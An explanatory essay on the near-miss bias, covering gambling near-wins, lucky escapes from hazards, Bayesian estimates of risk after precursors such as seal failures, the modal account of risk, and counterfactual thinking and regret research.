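# The near-miss bias: how almost winning and almost losing change judgements of risk

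## What a near miss is and what the bias is said to be

A near miss is an outcome that comes close to a different and more important one. The near-miss bias is the tendency to let that closeness change later judgements and choices more than it should. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* (Wu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 51 Cambridge students played a wheel of fortune on a computer. The wheel had four equal quarters. One was a jackpot that paid ten times the bet, the opposite one was a penalty that cost ten times the bet, and the two between them were blank, so the player neither won nor lost. On each round, a student bet between 10p and 90p, then watched the pointer spin and slow down for five to seven seconds until it stopped.

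If a student bets 50p, the jackpot would win her £5 and the penalty would cost her £5. If the pointer stops in a blank quarter just before or just past the jackpot, she has had a near-win, an outcome that came close to a prize but did not win one. If it stops in a blank quarter at the edge of the penalty, she has had a near-loss, an outcome that came close to harm and was harmless largely by chance. If it stops in the middle of a blank quarter, she has had a full miss, which wins no prize and was not close to one. Gambling researchers use full misses as their comparison case. All three outcomes pay nothing, and on a fair wheel none of them changes the odds of the next spin.

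Researchers decide how close an outcome must be to count as a near miss. In the 2017 experiment the pointer stopped 1.8 degrees from the boundary on near-wins and near-losses, and 45 degrees from it on full misses. Wu, van Dijk and Clark (2014), in *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, used an earlier wheel with eight segments and counted any blank segment next to the jackpot as a near-win, which made a quarter of all spins near-wins. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, studied casino roulette players and counted a number as a near miss if it lay beside the winning number on either the wheel or the betting table. By that rule a bet on 11 is a near miss when the ball lands on 13, because the two numbers touch at a corner on the table, although they are not neighbours on the wheel. Of the 148 bets they considered, the rule counts 40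 as near misses when 13 wins. They concede that a near miss is "a psychological construct in the mind of the gambler", so the rule will leave out some bets that players feel they almost won and include others that they don't.

### One word for opposite events

The idea is older in gambling. Karhulahti (2024), in *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design*, traces it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who remarked in 1953 that "almost hitting the jack pot" makes a person more likely to play the machine. A slot machine pays generously for three bars in a row. Skinner reasoned that because bars are associated with the payout, seeing two bars and some other figure becomes a small reward in itself (psychologists call this a conditioned reinforcer), which costs the owner nothing. He inferred this from his theory of learning, and the experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, more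 than half a century later, failed to support it.

Reid (1986) defined a near miss as a failure that comes close to success, and gambling researchers still quote this definition. Work on hazards began separately at Georgetown University with *'Whew that Was Close!'* (Tinsley and Dillon-Merrill, 2012), a working paper whose original version dates from June 2005. (Robin Dillon-Merrill also publishes as Dillon.) The best-known paper in that line, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), described near misses as "events in which chance played a role in averting failure". That makes a near miss a kind of success, the reverse of Reid's usage. Sundali and colleagues match the two events with two exclamations, "Aww Schucks!" for almost winning and "That was a close one!" for avoiding an accident. Some gambling researchers have long thought "near win" a more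 logical name for almost winning, and Wu and colleagues adopted it in 2017 to stop readers confusing nearly winning with nearly losing.

The Georgetown researchers use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the examples of a house that a random pattern of trees saves from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens right before it hits a city. A house that survives because its owner built a retaining wall doesn't count. The wall will still be there for the next mudslide, so its owner has a good reason to feel safe, which the owner of the house behind the trees may not have. This distinction is much harder to make for a real storm than for an invented story, because luck and precaution usually both affect the outcome and nobody can rerun the weather to find out how much each contributed.

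### The two forms of the bias

In gambling, the bias is treating a near-win as more significant than an ordinary loss. A slot machine player who sees two cherries and a lemon feels that she is close to the prize, or that she is getting better at the game, and keeps playing. A cherry, a plum and a lemon would have paid her the same amount and been just as little help in predicting the next spin.

With hazards, the bias is treating a near-loss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager, and they rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about the same as one whose mission simply succeeded. In further studies, people who knew of an earlier near-loss chose a riskier option than people without that information.

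These are rather different mistakes. The gambler sees a difference between two failures that are equivalent in money and odds, while the people rating the manager overlook the difference between a sound project and a lucky one. Both mistakes can lead people to take more risk. The gambler may keep betting because the prize seems nearer, and a householder may go without flood insurance because the flood seems further off.

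Sundali and colleagues point out that the explanation for near-losses does not carry over to near-wins. If almost suffering a flood makes people act as if floods had become less likely, then almost hitting the jackpot should make a jackpot seem less likely, and the gambler should stop sooner. Yet several slot-machine experiments had reported longer play after near-wins. Sundali and colleagues suggest that a near-win might make a jackpot seem less likely to the gambler but also excite her enough to keep playing. This is a guess, but it explains why a researcher who only counts spins cannot tell what the player believes.

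Not everyone finds a near-loss reassuring. After skidding on ice and stopping short of a ditch, one driver might conclude that the car handles well, while another might buy winter tyres. Dillon calls the first reading a resilient near miss (a disaster that did not happen) and the second a vulnerable near miss (a disaster that almost happened). The title of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, refers to both possibilities. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American workplace health association AIHA, says that reassurance is much more common. It argues that most people have never had a serious accident, so their own experience gives them little reason to think that precautions are necessary, and they see another escape as a false alarm.

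### Judging decisions, feeling risk and taking risk

Giving a lucky manager full credit is an instance of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its outcome rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. For example, two people drive home drunk. One arrives safely and the other hits a cyclist. Their friends condemn the second driver far more harshly, though both made the same decision.

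The effect is large and it replicates. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 1.81 on average, while those who read that it failed rated it 0.45. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern in 1988, but with only 20 participants, each of whom saw both endings and could remember the earlier rating. In the 2023 study each person saw one ending, which is closer to how people learn of outcomes in life.

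Outcome bias cannot fully explain the near-miss bias. A near-win and a full miss have the same outcome, so a person who judged by outcomes alone would treat them the same. Outcome bias is also about how people judge decisions already made, while most near-miss research is about what people expect and do next.

When people act differently after a near miss, the cause can be a change in perceived risk or in risk attitude. Perceived risk is how likely or dangerous a person feels an event to be, as distinct from its calculated probability. A swimmer who has just watched a film about sharks feels that the sea is more dangerous, though nothing has changed at her beach. Risk attitude is a person's willingness to take a gamble with fixed probabilities and payoffs. For example, two colleagues may both know the odds of a coin toss for £20, but one accepts the bet and the other declines.

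Choices alone don't show whether a near miss has changed a person's perception of a risk or their attitude to it. A man who drops his flood insurance after a storm leaves his house undamaged may have become more willing to take risks, or he may now think of floods as less of a threat. *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, by Weber and Milliman, reports two studies of this ambiguity in how people choose from one situation to the next, and Weber (1999) argues that perception can change while a person's attitude to the risk as they perceive it stays constant. The distinction matters in practice because a vivid account of what the flood could have done might correct a mistaken sense of safety, but someone who sees the danger clearly and accepts it has no such mistake to correct.

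The Georgetown group attributes the bias to a change in perceived risk, in the sense of how dangerous a given probability feels. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, concluded that people did not recalculate the probabilities they were given; "they simply felt differently about the initial probabilities" (quoted by Sundali and colleagues). On this account, someone can correctly repeat the official probability of a flood and still be less afraid of it than before.

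### What it takes to show a bias

Researchers who claim to have found a bias have to show an effect, state its direction, and name a standard that the effect violates.

Studies of the effect should compare a near-win with a full miss, since everybody expects a win to feel different from a failure. A near-loss can be compared with a plain success, to test whether people notice the luck, or with no relevant experience, to test whether the lucky escape changes what they do.

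The direction of a reaction matters because people can react to near misses in opposite ways. Among the roulette players Sundali and colleagues observed, some avoided the numbers that had been near misses on the previous spin and others bet on them. The average effect in such a group could be close to zero even if nearly every player had responded.

The standard causes the most trouble. In the heart-operation study, the rule is that the outcome should not count against the physician's decision, because the physician could not have known how the operation would end. Most participants did not accept this rule, which the researchers say they broke. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The finding still has support from the minority who did accept the rule. Their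 ratings differed by about 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure, though with so few of them the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

On a fair wheel, one spin gives no information about the next, so a near miss should not change a player's estimate of her chances. A player who bets again after a near miss has not necessarily made an error, though, because she may enjoy the suspense and understand what she is paying for it. Yong (2018) notes that in tasks involving skill, a near miss depends on what the person did and can therefore suggest how to do better: an archer whose arrow lands a finger's width to the left should aim a little to the right. A near miss on a slot machine does not show the player how to improve.

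Hazards fall somewhere in between. When a river rises to within an inch of the top of a levee, the town learns something about both the river and the levee, and a resident who changes her estimate of the danger may be reasoning well. Dillon and colleagues call the drop in perceived risk after a near-loss inappropriate "from a normative perspective". Whether the drop is inappropriate depends on how much a careful person should have learned from the escape.

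## What a near miss should change in a careful estimate of risk

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much the town behind the levee should learn from its escape. A resident lists the possibilities and decides how probable she thinks each one is. She then asks how probable the new observation would have been under each of them, and shifts her belief towards the possibilities that made it more probable. For two possibilities A and B and an observation E, the rule is:

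P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the observation was equally probable either way, so her belief should not change.

Suppose the resident thinks it equally likely that the river floods her street in 1% or 5% of years. Her estimate for next year is the average, 3%. If she learns only that this year brought no flood, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 95 to 99. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49%, and her estimate falls from 3% to 2.96%. Now suppose she also learns that the water came within an inch of the top. If that happens without a flood in 10% of years at the higher rate and 2% at the lower, the ratio is 5 to 1. The probability of the higher rate then rises from 50% to 83%, and her estimate rises from 3% to 4.3%.

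### Slot machines and lotteries

On a slot machine with independent spins and known odds, the gambler has no competing hypotheses about the odds to choose between. Suppose each of three reels shows a cherry one time in ten, so three cherries come up on average once in 1,000 spins. When the first two reels have stopped on cherries and the third is still turning, she really is closer to winning, because her chance has risen to one in ten. If the third reel then stops on a lemon, her chance on the next spin is one in 1,000 again.

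Bărboianu (2019) uses this structure in *The Epistemology of the Near Miss and Its Potential Contribution* to analyse the thought "I was that close". The gambler measures closeness by counting symbols. Two out of three matched, so she missed by one. But she also concludes that she should play again because next time she might not miss. Only probability can support a conclusion about the future, and the number of matching symbols is not a probability.

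The gambler's optimism combines two predictions, that she will get two cherries again and that she will then win. The probability of the prize is the product of the probabilities of these two steps. The rules of the game fix that product, so a position from which winning is easy must be hard to reach. The gambler pictures herself back in front of the third reel and forgets how seldom she gets there. Bărboianu regards this mistake as a special form of the conjunction fallacy, in which people overestimate the chance that two things will both happen.

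Bărboianu's main example is a lottery that draws six balls from 49. A player needs four matches for a prize and has three after five balls. The last ball gives her a 6.8% chance of winning, which feels close. Bărboianu puts the chance of reaching that position at about 0.5% and says a weekly player would wait another 17 years to be there again. These figures are inconsistent, and both make the position seem rarer than it is. Of the 1,906,884 possible sets of five balls, 18,060 contain exactly three of her numbers, which is 0.95%, or about once in two years of weekly draws. His argument still holds, because the chance of reaching the position and then winning is only 0.065%.

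Bărboianu's remedy is to stop splitting the outcome into a part that matched and a part that did not, so that cherry, cherry, lemon is seen as one losing combination among many rather than a near win. He calls this the no-split strategy and offers it as an untested idea for therapy. He wants something beyond ordinary lessons in probability because those have a mixed record. In a review of 19 studies of school gambling courses, only nine tried to measure behaviour, and five of those reported a significant change. The no-split view goes a little too far as a description of the game, because the gambler's chance of winning did rise before the third reel stopped. She remembers that correctly but mistakenly carries it over to the next spin.

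Frequent near-wins are evidence that a slot machine is generous only if they are more common on generous machines than on stingy ones. Bărboianu describes how manufacturers arrange for prize symbols to appear just above and below the payline (the line on which symbols count) far more often than the odds of winning would suggest. Near-wins can therefore be frequent on a stingy machine too, so a gambler who does not know the odds has no good reason to take them as encouragement.

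### Storms with known odds, and tasks of skill

A householder whose storm risk is known is in much the same position as the gambler. If meteorologists have established that a damaging storm reaches her house in 2% of years, and one year does not affect the next, then the risk is still 2% after a storm turns away at the last minute. She has no reason to feel safer or to think her luck is running out. Researchers who study reactions to storms often tell participants the probability so that an earlier escape gives them no new information about it.

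Real householders seldom know the figure so exactly, and a storm can also show how well a house withstands wind. If the wind reached the house and the roof held, the householder has learned something about the roof that she would not have learned from a storm that passed ten miles out to sea.

Bărboianu exempts games of throwing at a target from his analysis, and Bayes' rule shows why skill is different. Suppose a coach thinks a new archer is equally likely to be an expert or a beginner. Experts land an arrow just outside the bullseye on 40% of their shots and beginners on 10%. One such arrow raises the probability that she is an expert from 50% to 80%. The coach can learn from the near miss because the archer will have the same skill on her next shot. A slot machine has no lasting property like this that the gambler doesn't already know.

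### Two barriers and twenty launches

The risk of an accident in an engineered system is harder to estimate, because several things can be uncertain at once and a near-loss gives evidence about more than one of them. For example, a rocket might have two seals and have an accident only if both fail on the same launch. The engineer does not know how often either seal fails, so she needs a way to express her uncertainty about each failure rate.

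A common choice is the beta distribution. Beta(1,99) roughly describes the belief of someone who has seen one failure and 99 successes. Its mean is 1/100, or 1%. To update by Bayes' rule after each trial, she adds one to the first number for a failure or one to the second for a success, then recalculates the mean.

She starts with Beta(1,99) for the first seal. For the second seal, on launches where the first has already failed, she starts with Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%. Her initial estimate of an accident is 1% of 10%, or 0.1% per launch.

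Over the next 20 launches the first seal fails seven times, and the second holds all seven times. Adding seven failures and 13 successes changes her belief about the first seal to Beta(8,112), with a mean of 8/120, or 6.7%. Adding seven successes changes her belief about the second to Beta(1,16), with a mean of 1/17, or 5.9%. Her estimate for the first seal has risen by more than her estimate for the second has fallen, so the product of the two means, the risk per launch, is now about 0.39%, nearly four times what she began with.

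A colleague writes down only "20 launches, no accident". He also begins at 0.1%, with a Beta(1,999) belief about accidents as a whole. Twenty launches without an accident change this to Beta(1,1019), and his estimate falls to about 0.098%. His arithmetic is correct, but his estimate is a quarter of hers because he left out the seven failures.

Suppose instead that years of bench tests have established that the first seal fails on 20% of launches. The engineer's estimate starts at 20% of 10%, or 2%. When the first seal fails again, she learns nothing new about it, but she sees the second seal pass another test, so each near-loss should now make her less worried. The table gives her estimate after 20 launches without an accident, for different numbers of near-losses.

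| Near-losses in 20 launches | First seal's failure rate uncertain (starts at 0.1%) | First seal's failure rate known to be 20% (starts at 2%) | Only accidents recorded (starts at 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083% | 2.0% | 0.098% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 1.8% | 0.098% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 1.5% | 0.098% |
| 7 | 0.39% | 1.2% | 0.098% |

How a near-loss should change the accident estimate depends partly on how much evidence there is about the first seal. An estimate that this seal fails 1% of the time could rest on one failure in 100 trials or on 100 failures in 10,000. If the first seal then fails on a single launch and the second holds, the accident estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.18% in the first case and falls to 0.092% in the second. With ten failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate barely changes, because the first seal's failure raises it about as much as the second seal's success lowers it. Two engineers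 with the same initial estimate can therefore be right to revise it in opposite directions after the same near-loss, if they have different amounts of evidence about the first seal.

The calculation also assumes that trouble with the first seal is no reason to doubt the second, but often it is, for example when the same tired crew fits both. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) explains that an analyst who uses Bayes' rule on such data needs a joint starting belief that allows the safety systems to depend on each other. If poor fitting is a likely cause of the seven failures, the engineer should give the second seal less credit for its seven successes, and the true risk may be higher than 0.39%.

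### When feeling safer is an error

Complacency after a near-loss is a mistake when the event should have raised the estimate of risk, as with the uncertain first seal. It is also a mistake when there was nothing to learn from the event, as with the storm whose probability the householder already knew. Complacency is reasonable when she already knew how often the danger arises and the escape showed that her protection works better than she had feared.

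That last condition is hard to meet if the escape was luck. If trees saved a house from a mudslide, the owner cannot treat them as a barrier that passed a test. If she knows that trees stop about half of such slides, her escape does not change that figure. She may have learned that slides come down her hill, which should worry her more. Because a near-loss is largely a matter of chance, a survivor who knows it was chance will seldom be justified in feeling safer. But survivors often don't know, and someone who sees only that the house is standing may reasonably give some credit to a sturdy wall that had nothing to do with it.

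Dillon and Tinsley considered whether Bayesian updating could explain their participants' riskier choices, but participants perceived less risk without necessarily lowering the probability they gave to failure. Someone who has learned that a system is safer should both worry less and give failure a lower probability, so a fall in worry alone is harder to defend as learning.

Even a sound lesson can fail when conditions change. The risk consultant Peter Sandman, writing for AIHA, observes that every nurse has broken infection-control rules many times without anyone falling ill. Nurses often conclude that "Infection control is pretty forgiving", and they may well be right about the germs they usually meet. But Ebola leaves much less room for error, and their past lapses never tested their protection against it. Similarly, NASA had come through many strikes by loose foam before it lost the shuttle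 Columbia, but it had tested its shuttles only against the strikes that happened to occur.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Safety engineers apply this reasoning by looking for accident precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable situation". The seven launches on which only the first seal failed are precursors in this sense.

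The method exists because serious accidents are too rare to count. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. But at John F. Kennedy airport alone, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 encounters, or about once in 18,600. An analyst with only the collision record would count zero collisions and have very little idea how reassuring that was. With the near-collisions, she has a rate that she can compare with other airports and with the following month. To turn that rate into a risk of collision, she still has to estimate how often a three-second gap would become a collision, which is the same kind of problem as estimating how often the second seal would fail.

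Bier and Mosleh published an approach to analysing precursors in 1991, and statisticians have since proposed several ways of combining the counts. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, simulated accidents to see which formulas perform best. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, use a hierarchical version of Bayes' rule, which can draw on many similar sites to form a starting belief about one of them. For example, an analyst estimating the risk of a blowout on an offshore rig can count gas leaks and failed safety valves across all the rigs in the region, then adjust the result using that rig's own record. This partly answers the objection that the engineer in the example of the two seals seems to have chosen Beta(1,99) arbitrarily.

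An organisation without such data must still learn from the one or two events it has had. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. The organisation can experience the rare event more richly, for example by collecting many people's accounts of it and attending to more than whether it ended well. It can also simulate events it never experienced by working through how things might have gone. Both methods suit a near-loss, because investigators can reconstruct in great detail how the first seal failed and ask what would have happened on a colder day.

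Neither method supplies a likelihood ratio, and people can disagree about what almost happened. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* states that the methods do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, writes that after a single accident it is hard to tell which earlier conditions were precursors and which were coincidences. In hindsight, nearly every accident has something that looks like a precursor. To know whether it mattered, an investigator also needs to know how often it occurs on days when nothing goes wrong.

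Where the pattern is clear, precursors can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Tamuz describes how analysts of confidential reports from American pilots noticed that skilled crews had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. As with the two seals, there were two barriers: the prescribed distance was the first and the pilots' skill was the second. The crews' recoveries showed that the pilots were good but, more importantly, the incidents showed that the distance was too short. The finding did not reach the officials who could have changed the rule, and they acted only after several accidents.

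### Whether it could easily have happened

The discussion so far treats risk as probability. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks that probability leaves something out, and his modal account of risk seems well suited to near misses. On this account, the risk of an event depends on how different the actual world would have to be for it to occur. If very little would have to change, the risk is high, even if the event is improbable.

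An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with Alex Honnold, who climbed the rock face of El Capitan without ropes. He was so skilled and well prepared that he probably would not fall. Yet one misplaced foot would have killed him, so it seems wrong to call the climb low-risk. Another example is a lottery in which the holder of the drawn number dies. Any given player will almost certainly survive, but she would die if a few balls fell differently.

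In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) closely examine Pritchard's main argument, which compares two bombs. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for the second bomb, but judges the first far riskier because it could easily go off.

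Ebert and colleagues doubt that the example shows this. The odds against the second bomb exploding seem much longer than fourteen million to one. A bookmaker offered them 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one described, and if all three events were independent and that improbable, the odds would be 125 billion to one. People may also find a lottery draw easier to imagine than the Queen speaking Polish. When Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people, respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, but most said the risk of an explosion was equal.

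If Pritchard is right anyway, his account supports part of what a shaken survivor feels. The house behind the trees was in danger because a slightly different pattern of trees would have let the mud through, even if such slides are known to be extremely rare. A survivor who says "that was dangerous" may not be claiming that the probability has gone up. The account also gives a reason not to rate a lucky project manager as highly as one whose mission was sound, since the lucky manager's mission could easily have failed.

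The modal view gives the gambler much less support. As Ebert and colleagues describe it, any lottery result could come about as easily as any other. A ticket that misses by one number is therefore no closer to winning, in Pritchard's sense, than a ticket that misses by six. The same holds for an electronic slot machine that picks the whole combination at random and then displays it on reels. Cherry, cherry, lemon looks closer to the jackpot than cherry, plum, lemon, but in both cases the machine would have had to pick a different combination. A physical wheel that stops just short of the jackpot may be different, since a slightly harder push could have carried it there.

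The modal account is hard to apply when someone has to decide what to do next. Nothing is closer to the actual world than the actual world, so anything that happens was at the highest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues give the example of a person about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is at its maximum, so she cannot judge the risk to be low without already believing that the wall is free of asbestos. Pritchard has replied that she can still make a reasonable judgement of modal risk from the evidence she has. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) argues that this does not help, because evidence good enough to show that the modal risk is low would also show that there is no asbestos, and then she would not need to think about risk.

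This objection is weaker against a judgement about a near-loss, because the survivor already knows that the harm did not occur and is asking only how easily it could have. It matters again when she asks about the next storm. The modal account also has difficulty with repeated risks. Ebert and colleagues show that, on this account, the risk of rolling a five or a six is no higher than the risk of rolling a five, because the nearest world in which either number comes up is no nearer than the nearest world in which a five does. By the same logic, 20 launches together carry no more risk of an accident than the riskiest launch among them. An agency deciding whether to fly 20 more times needs a measure that grows with the number of launches, so it has to return to probability.

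## Two theories of why near misses affect us: imagined alternatives and shifting reference points

A near miss can change how people feel even when they have learned nothing from it. Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is that people compare what happened with a counterfactual, an imagined alternative, and a near miss makes that alternative easy to imagine. The second comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which a near miss might move. The two explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what a gambler will bet next and what a householder will next spend on insurance.

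### Two travellers who miss their flights

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, told students about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights due to leave at the same time. A traffic jam holds them up, and they arrive 30 minutes after the scheduled departure time. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Asked which man would be more upset, 96% of the students chose Mr Tees.

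Mr Crane and Mr Tees both missed their flights, and both expected to, because they sat in the same traffic and knew the time. Higher hopes therefore can't explain why Mr Tees is more upset. Kahneman and Tversky argue that he can imagine arriving five minutes earlier more easily than Mr Crane can imagine arriving half an hour earlier.

Kahneman and Tversky called this process the simulation heuristic. A person imagines how events might unfold, notices how easily they lead to a certain result, and takes that ease as a measure of how strongly the real situation tended towards that result. For example, someone who wonders how close German scientists came to building an atomic bomb has no frequencies to count, so she judges by how easily she can imagine them succeeding.

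People tend to imagine alternatives that replace something unusual with what normally happens. In another study, about 60 students read that a Mr Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route home, along the shore, to enjoy the view. At a crossroads, a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car and killed him. A similar number of students read a version in which he took his usual route but left work early. All of them completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. In the version with the unusual route, 33 students changed the route and two changed the time. In the version with the early departure, 16 changed the time and eight changed the route. Kahneman and Tversky called a change from the exceptional to the normal "downhill" because it takes less effort to imagine than the reverse.

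No student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossroads two or three seconds earlier. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people don't undo events by replacing one arbitrary number with another. This makes gambling near misses harder to explain, because a pointer that stops 1.8 degrees from a jackpot also misses by an arbitrary number. Perhaps the wheel is different because the player watches the gap close and can see the prize beside the pointer, so she doesn't have to search for an alternative. But the rules from the Jones study alone would not lead us to expect gamblers to care about near-wins.

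When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they also tend to change whatever they are paying attention to. In another version of the story, some students completed the sentence for the teenager's family, and 68% of them removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the car keys off the living-room table. Only 28% of those who wrote for Mr Jones's family mentioned the teenager. Two people can therefore learn different lessons from the same near-loss. After two aircraft almost collide, for example, the pilot and the controller may each think about what they themselves should have done.

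Kahneman and Dale Miller generalized these ideas in their 1986 norm theory. They argued that people often decide how normal an event is only after it has happened, by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. If those alternatives are very different from the event, it seems abnormal, and people react to it more strongly. On this view, a person can be disappointed without having hoped for anything beforehand. Mr Tees, for example, had given up on his flight but could still be disappointed to learn that it had only just left.

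In 1990, Kahneman and Carol Varey interpreted the statement that something "almost" happened as a claim about causes. To say that a runner almost won is to say that, at some point late in the race, things were moving towards her victory. A runner who was gaining on the leader at the finish almost won, while one who led for the first lap and then faded did not. They distinguished this tendency, which appears as the event unfolds, from a lasting disposition such as the runner's speed, which a well-informed observer could have known in advance.

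This helps explain why people treat "almost" as evidence. A storm that heads straight for a town and turns away at the last minute really was on course to hit it. The third reel of an electronic slot machine slows down as if it were on course for the cherry, but the result has already been determined, so the gambler sees a tendency that isn't there.

### Predicted regret and real regret

The 96% figure is based on what students thought a stranger would feel. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared such predictions with the feelings of people who had really missed something. Subway riders expected to feel much more regret if they nearly caught a train than if they clearly missed it. But riders who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that people are better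 at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

Gilbert and colleagues found the same in a contest based on the television show *The Price is Right*. Students arranged household products by price in two orders and entered one for a prize. A student nearly won if the order she had rejected was the right one. Students expected this to cause more regret than getting both orders wrong, but it didn't.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that a small consolation prize had reduced losers' regret. They ran the contest without one and offered $10 for a correct order. People who lost narrowly now felt more regret than people who lost by a wide margin. They also averaged 146 on a regret scale from 0 to 225, compared with 104 for people who only imagined losing narrowly. However, the 146 excludes 12 of the 30 narrow losers, who did not believe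 some part of what the experimenters told them. Those 12 averaged 95, so including them would have lowered the average to about 125. Near misses probably cause extra regret in some settings, but the airport story makes the effect look larger and more dependable than it is.

### Better or worse, added or removed

A near-win brings to mind a better outcome, called an upward counterfactual ("I could have had the jackpot"), which tends to cause regret. A near-loss brings to mind a worse outcome, called a downward counterfactual ("I could have lost everything"), which tends to cause relief. These comparisons can affect how people feel more than the amount they win. In a gambling study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, people who won $5 and avoided a large loss were more pleased than people who won $9 and missed an even larger win.

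Counterfactuals also differ in whether they add something to the past or remove something from it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone caught in the rain might think "If only I had an umbrella", which is additive, or "If only it hadn't rained today", which is subtractive.

On a wheel of fortune, whether the player imagines an additive or a subtractive alternative depends on where the pointer stops. If it stops just before the jackpot, she can add a little more movement in her mind. If it has just passed the jackpot, she has to imagine undoing movement she has already seen. Wu and colleagues expected her to feel unluckier when the pointer had passed the prize, and thought she might bet more when it had stopped short. The umbrella example suggests something to do next time, but the player can't add a push to the next spin, so any extra eagerness to bet has to come from how the near-win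 feels.

### Comparing and imagining

Keith Markman and Matthew McMullen proposed in 2003 that the same counterfactual can have opposite effects, depending on how a person uses it. Suppose a lorry misses a cyclist by a few inches. She may compare what happened with being hit, which Markman and McMullen call evaluation, and feel relieved that she is unhurt. Or she may imagine the collision as if it were happening to her, which they call reflection, and ride home shaking.

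Almost winning works the same way. A gambler who compares her empty tray with the jackpot feels she has missed out. If she imagines the coins pouring into the tray, she may enjoy some of the excitement of winning. This would explain how a near-win can upset one player and thrill another, or do both to the same player at once.

Some evidence suggests that circumstances affect whether people imagine or compare. *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes* (McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock, 2005) describes McMullen and Markman's study of basketball playoffs, in which two teams play a series of games. Players, coaches and journalists were more likely to find a close loss encouraging early in the series and painful in the final games. A team that almost wins an early game can still expect to win the next one. If that is what matters, gambling should favour imagining over comparing, because slot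 machine players can always spin again.

Dillon's two readings of a near-loss fit this model fairly well. Someone who imagines the water in her living room is likely to see a disaster that almost happened, while someone who compares her dry house with a flooded one may see a disaster that did not happen. Under the simulation heuristic, people judge how likely a flood is by how easily they can imagine it, so a flood that almost happened should seem more likely afterwards. Dillon and Tinsley reported the opposite effect, complacency, so the heuristic alone cannot explain their results.

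The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any reaction. Researchers can say that people who became calmer after a near-loss were comparing, and that those who became more afraid were imagining. To test the model, they have to decide in advance who will compare and who will imagine, or instruct people to do one or the other.

Predictions about what people do next have a similar problem. Wohl and Enzle (2003), in *The effects of near wins and near losses on self-perceived personal luck*, point out that many psychologists see upward counterfactuals as preparation. For example, a student who thinks "I could have passed" studies harder for the next exam. This suggests that gamblers should bet more after a near-win. Wohl and Enzle object that practice doesn't improve anyone's chances on a wheel. They expected people to bet more after a near-loss, because escaping a bad result makes them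 feel lucky. In their first experiment, the players' counterfactuals explained neither how lucky they felt nor how much they bet.

### Silver and bronze medallists

The best-known evidence for the counterfactual account comes from the Olympics. Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995), in *When less is more*, had students watch footage of medallists at the 1992 Summer Games and rate how the athletes appeared to feel, from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). Immediately after their events, bronze medallists averaged 7.1 and silver medallists 4.8. On the podium, bronze medallists averaged 5.7 and silver medallists 4.3. The researchers concluded that silver medallists compare themselves with the winner, whereas bronze medallists compare themselves with whoever came fourth and left without a medal.

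This is a claim about categories as well as distance. Athletes notice the boundary between first and second place because coming second is not much like winning, and the one between third and fourth because fourth place gets no medal. Medvec and Savitsky found something similar with exam grades in 1997. Students who imagined a B− that only just reached the B range felt better than students who imagined a B+ that fell just short of an A.

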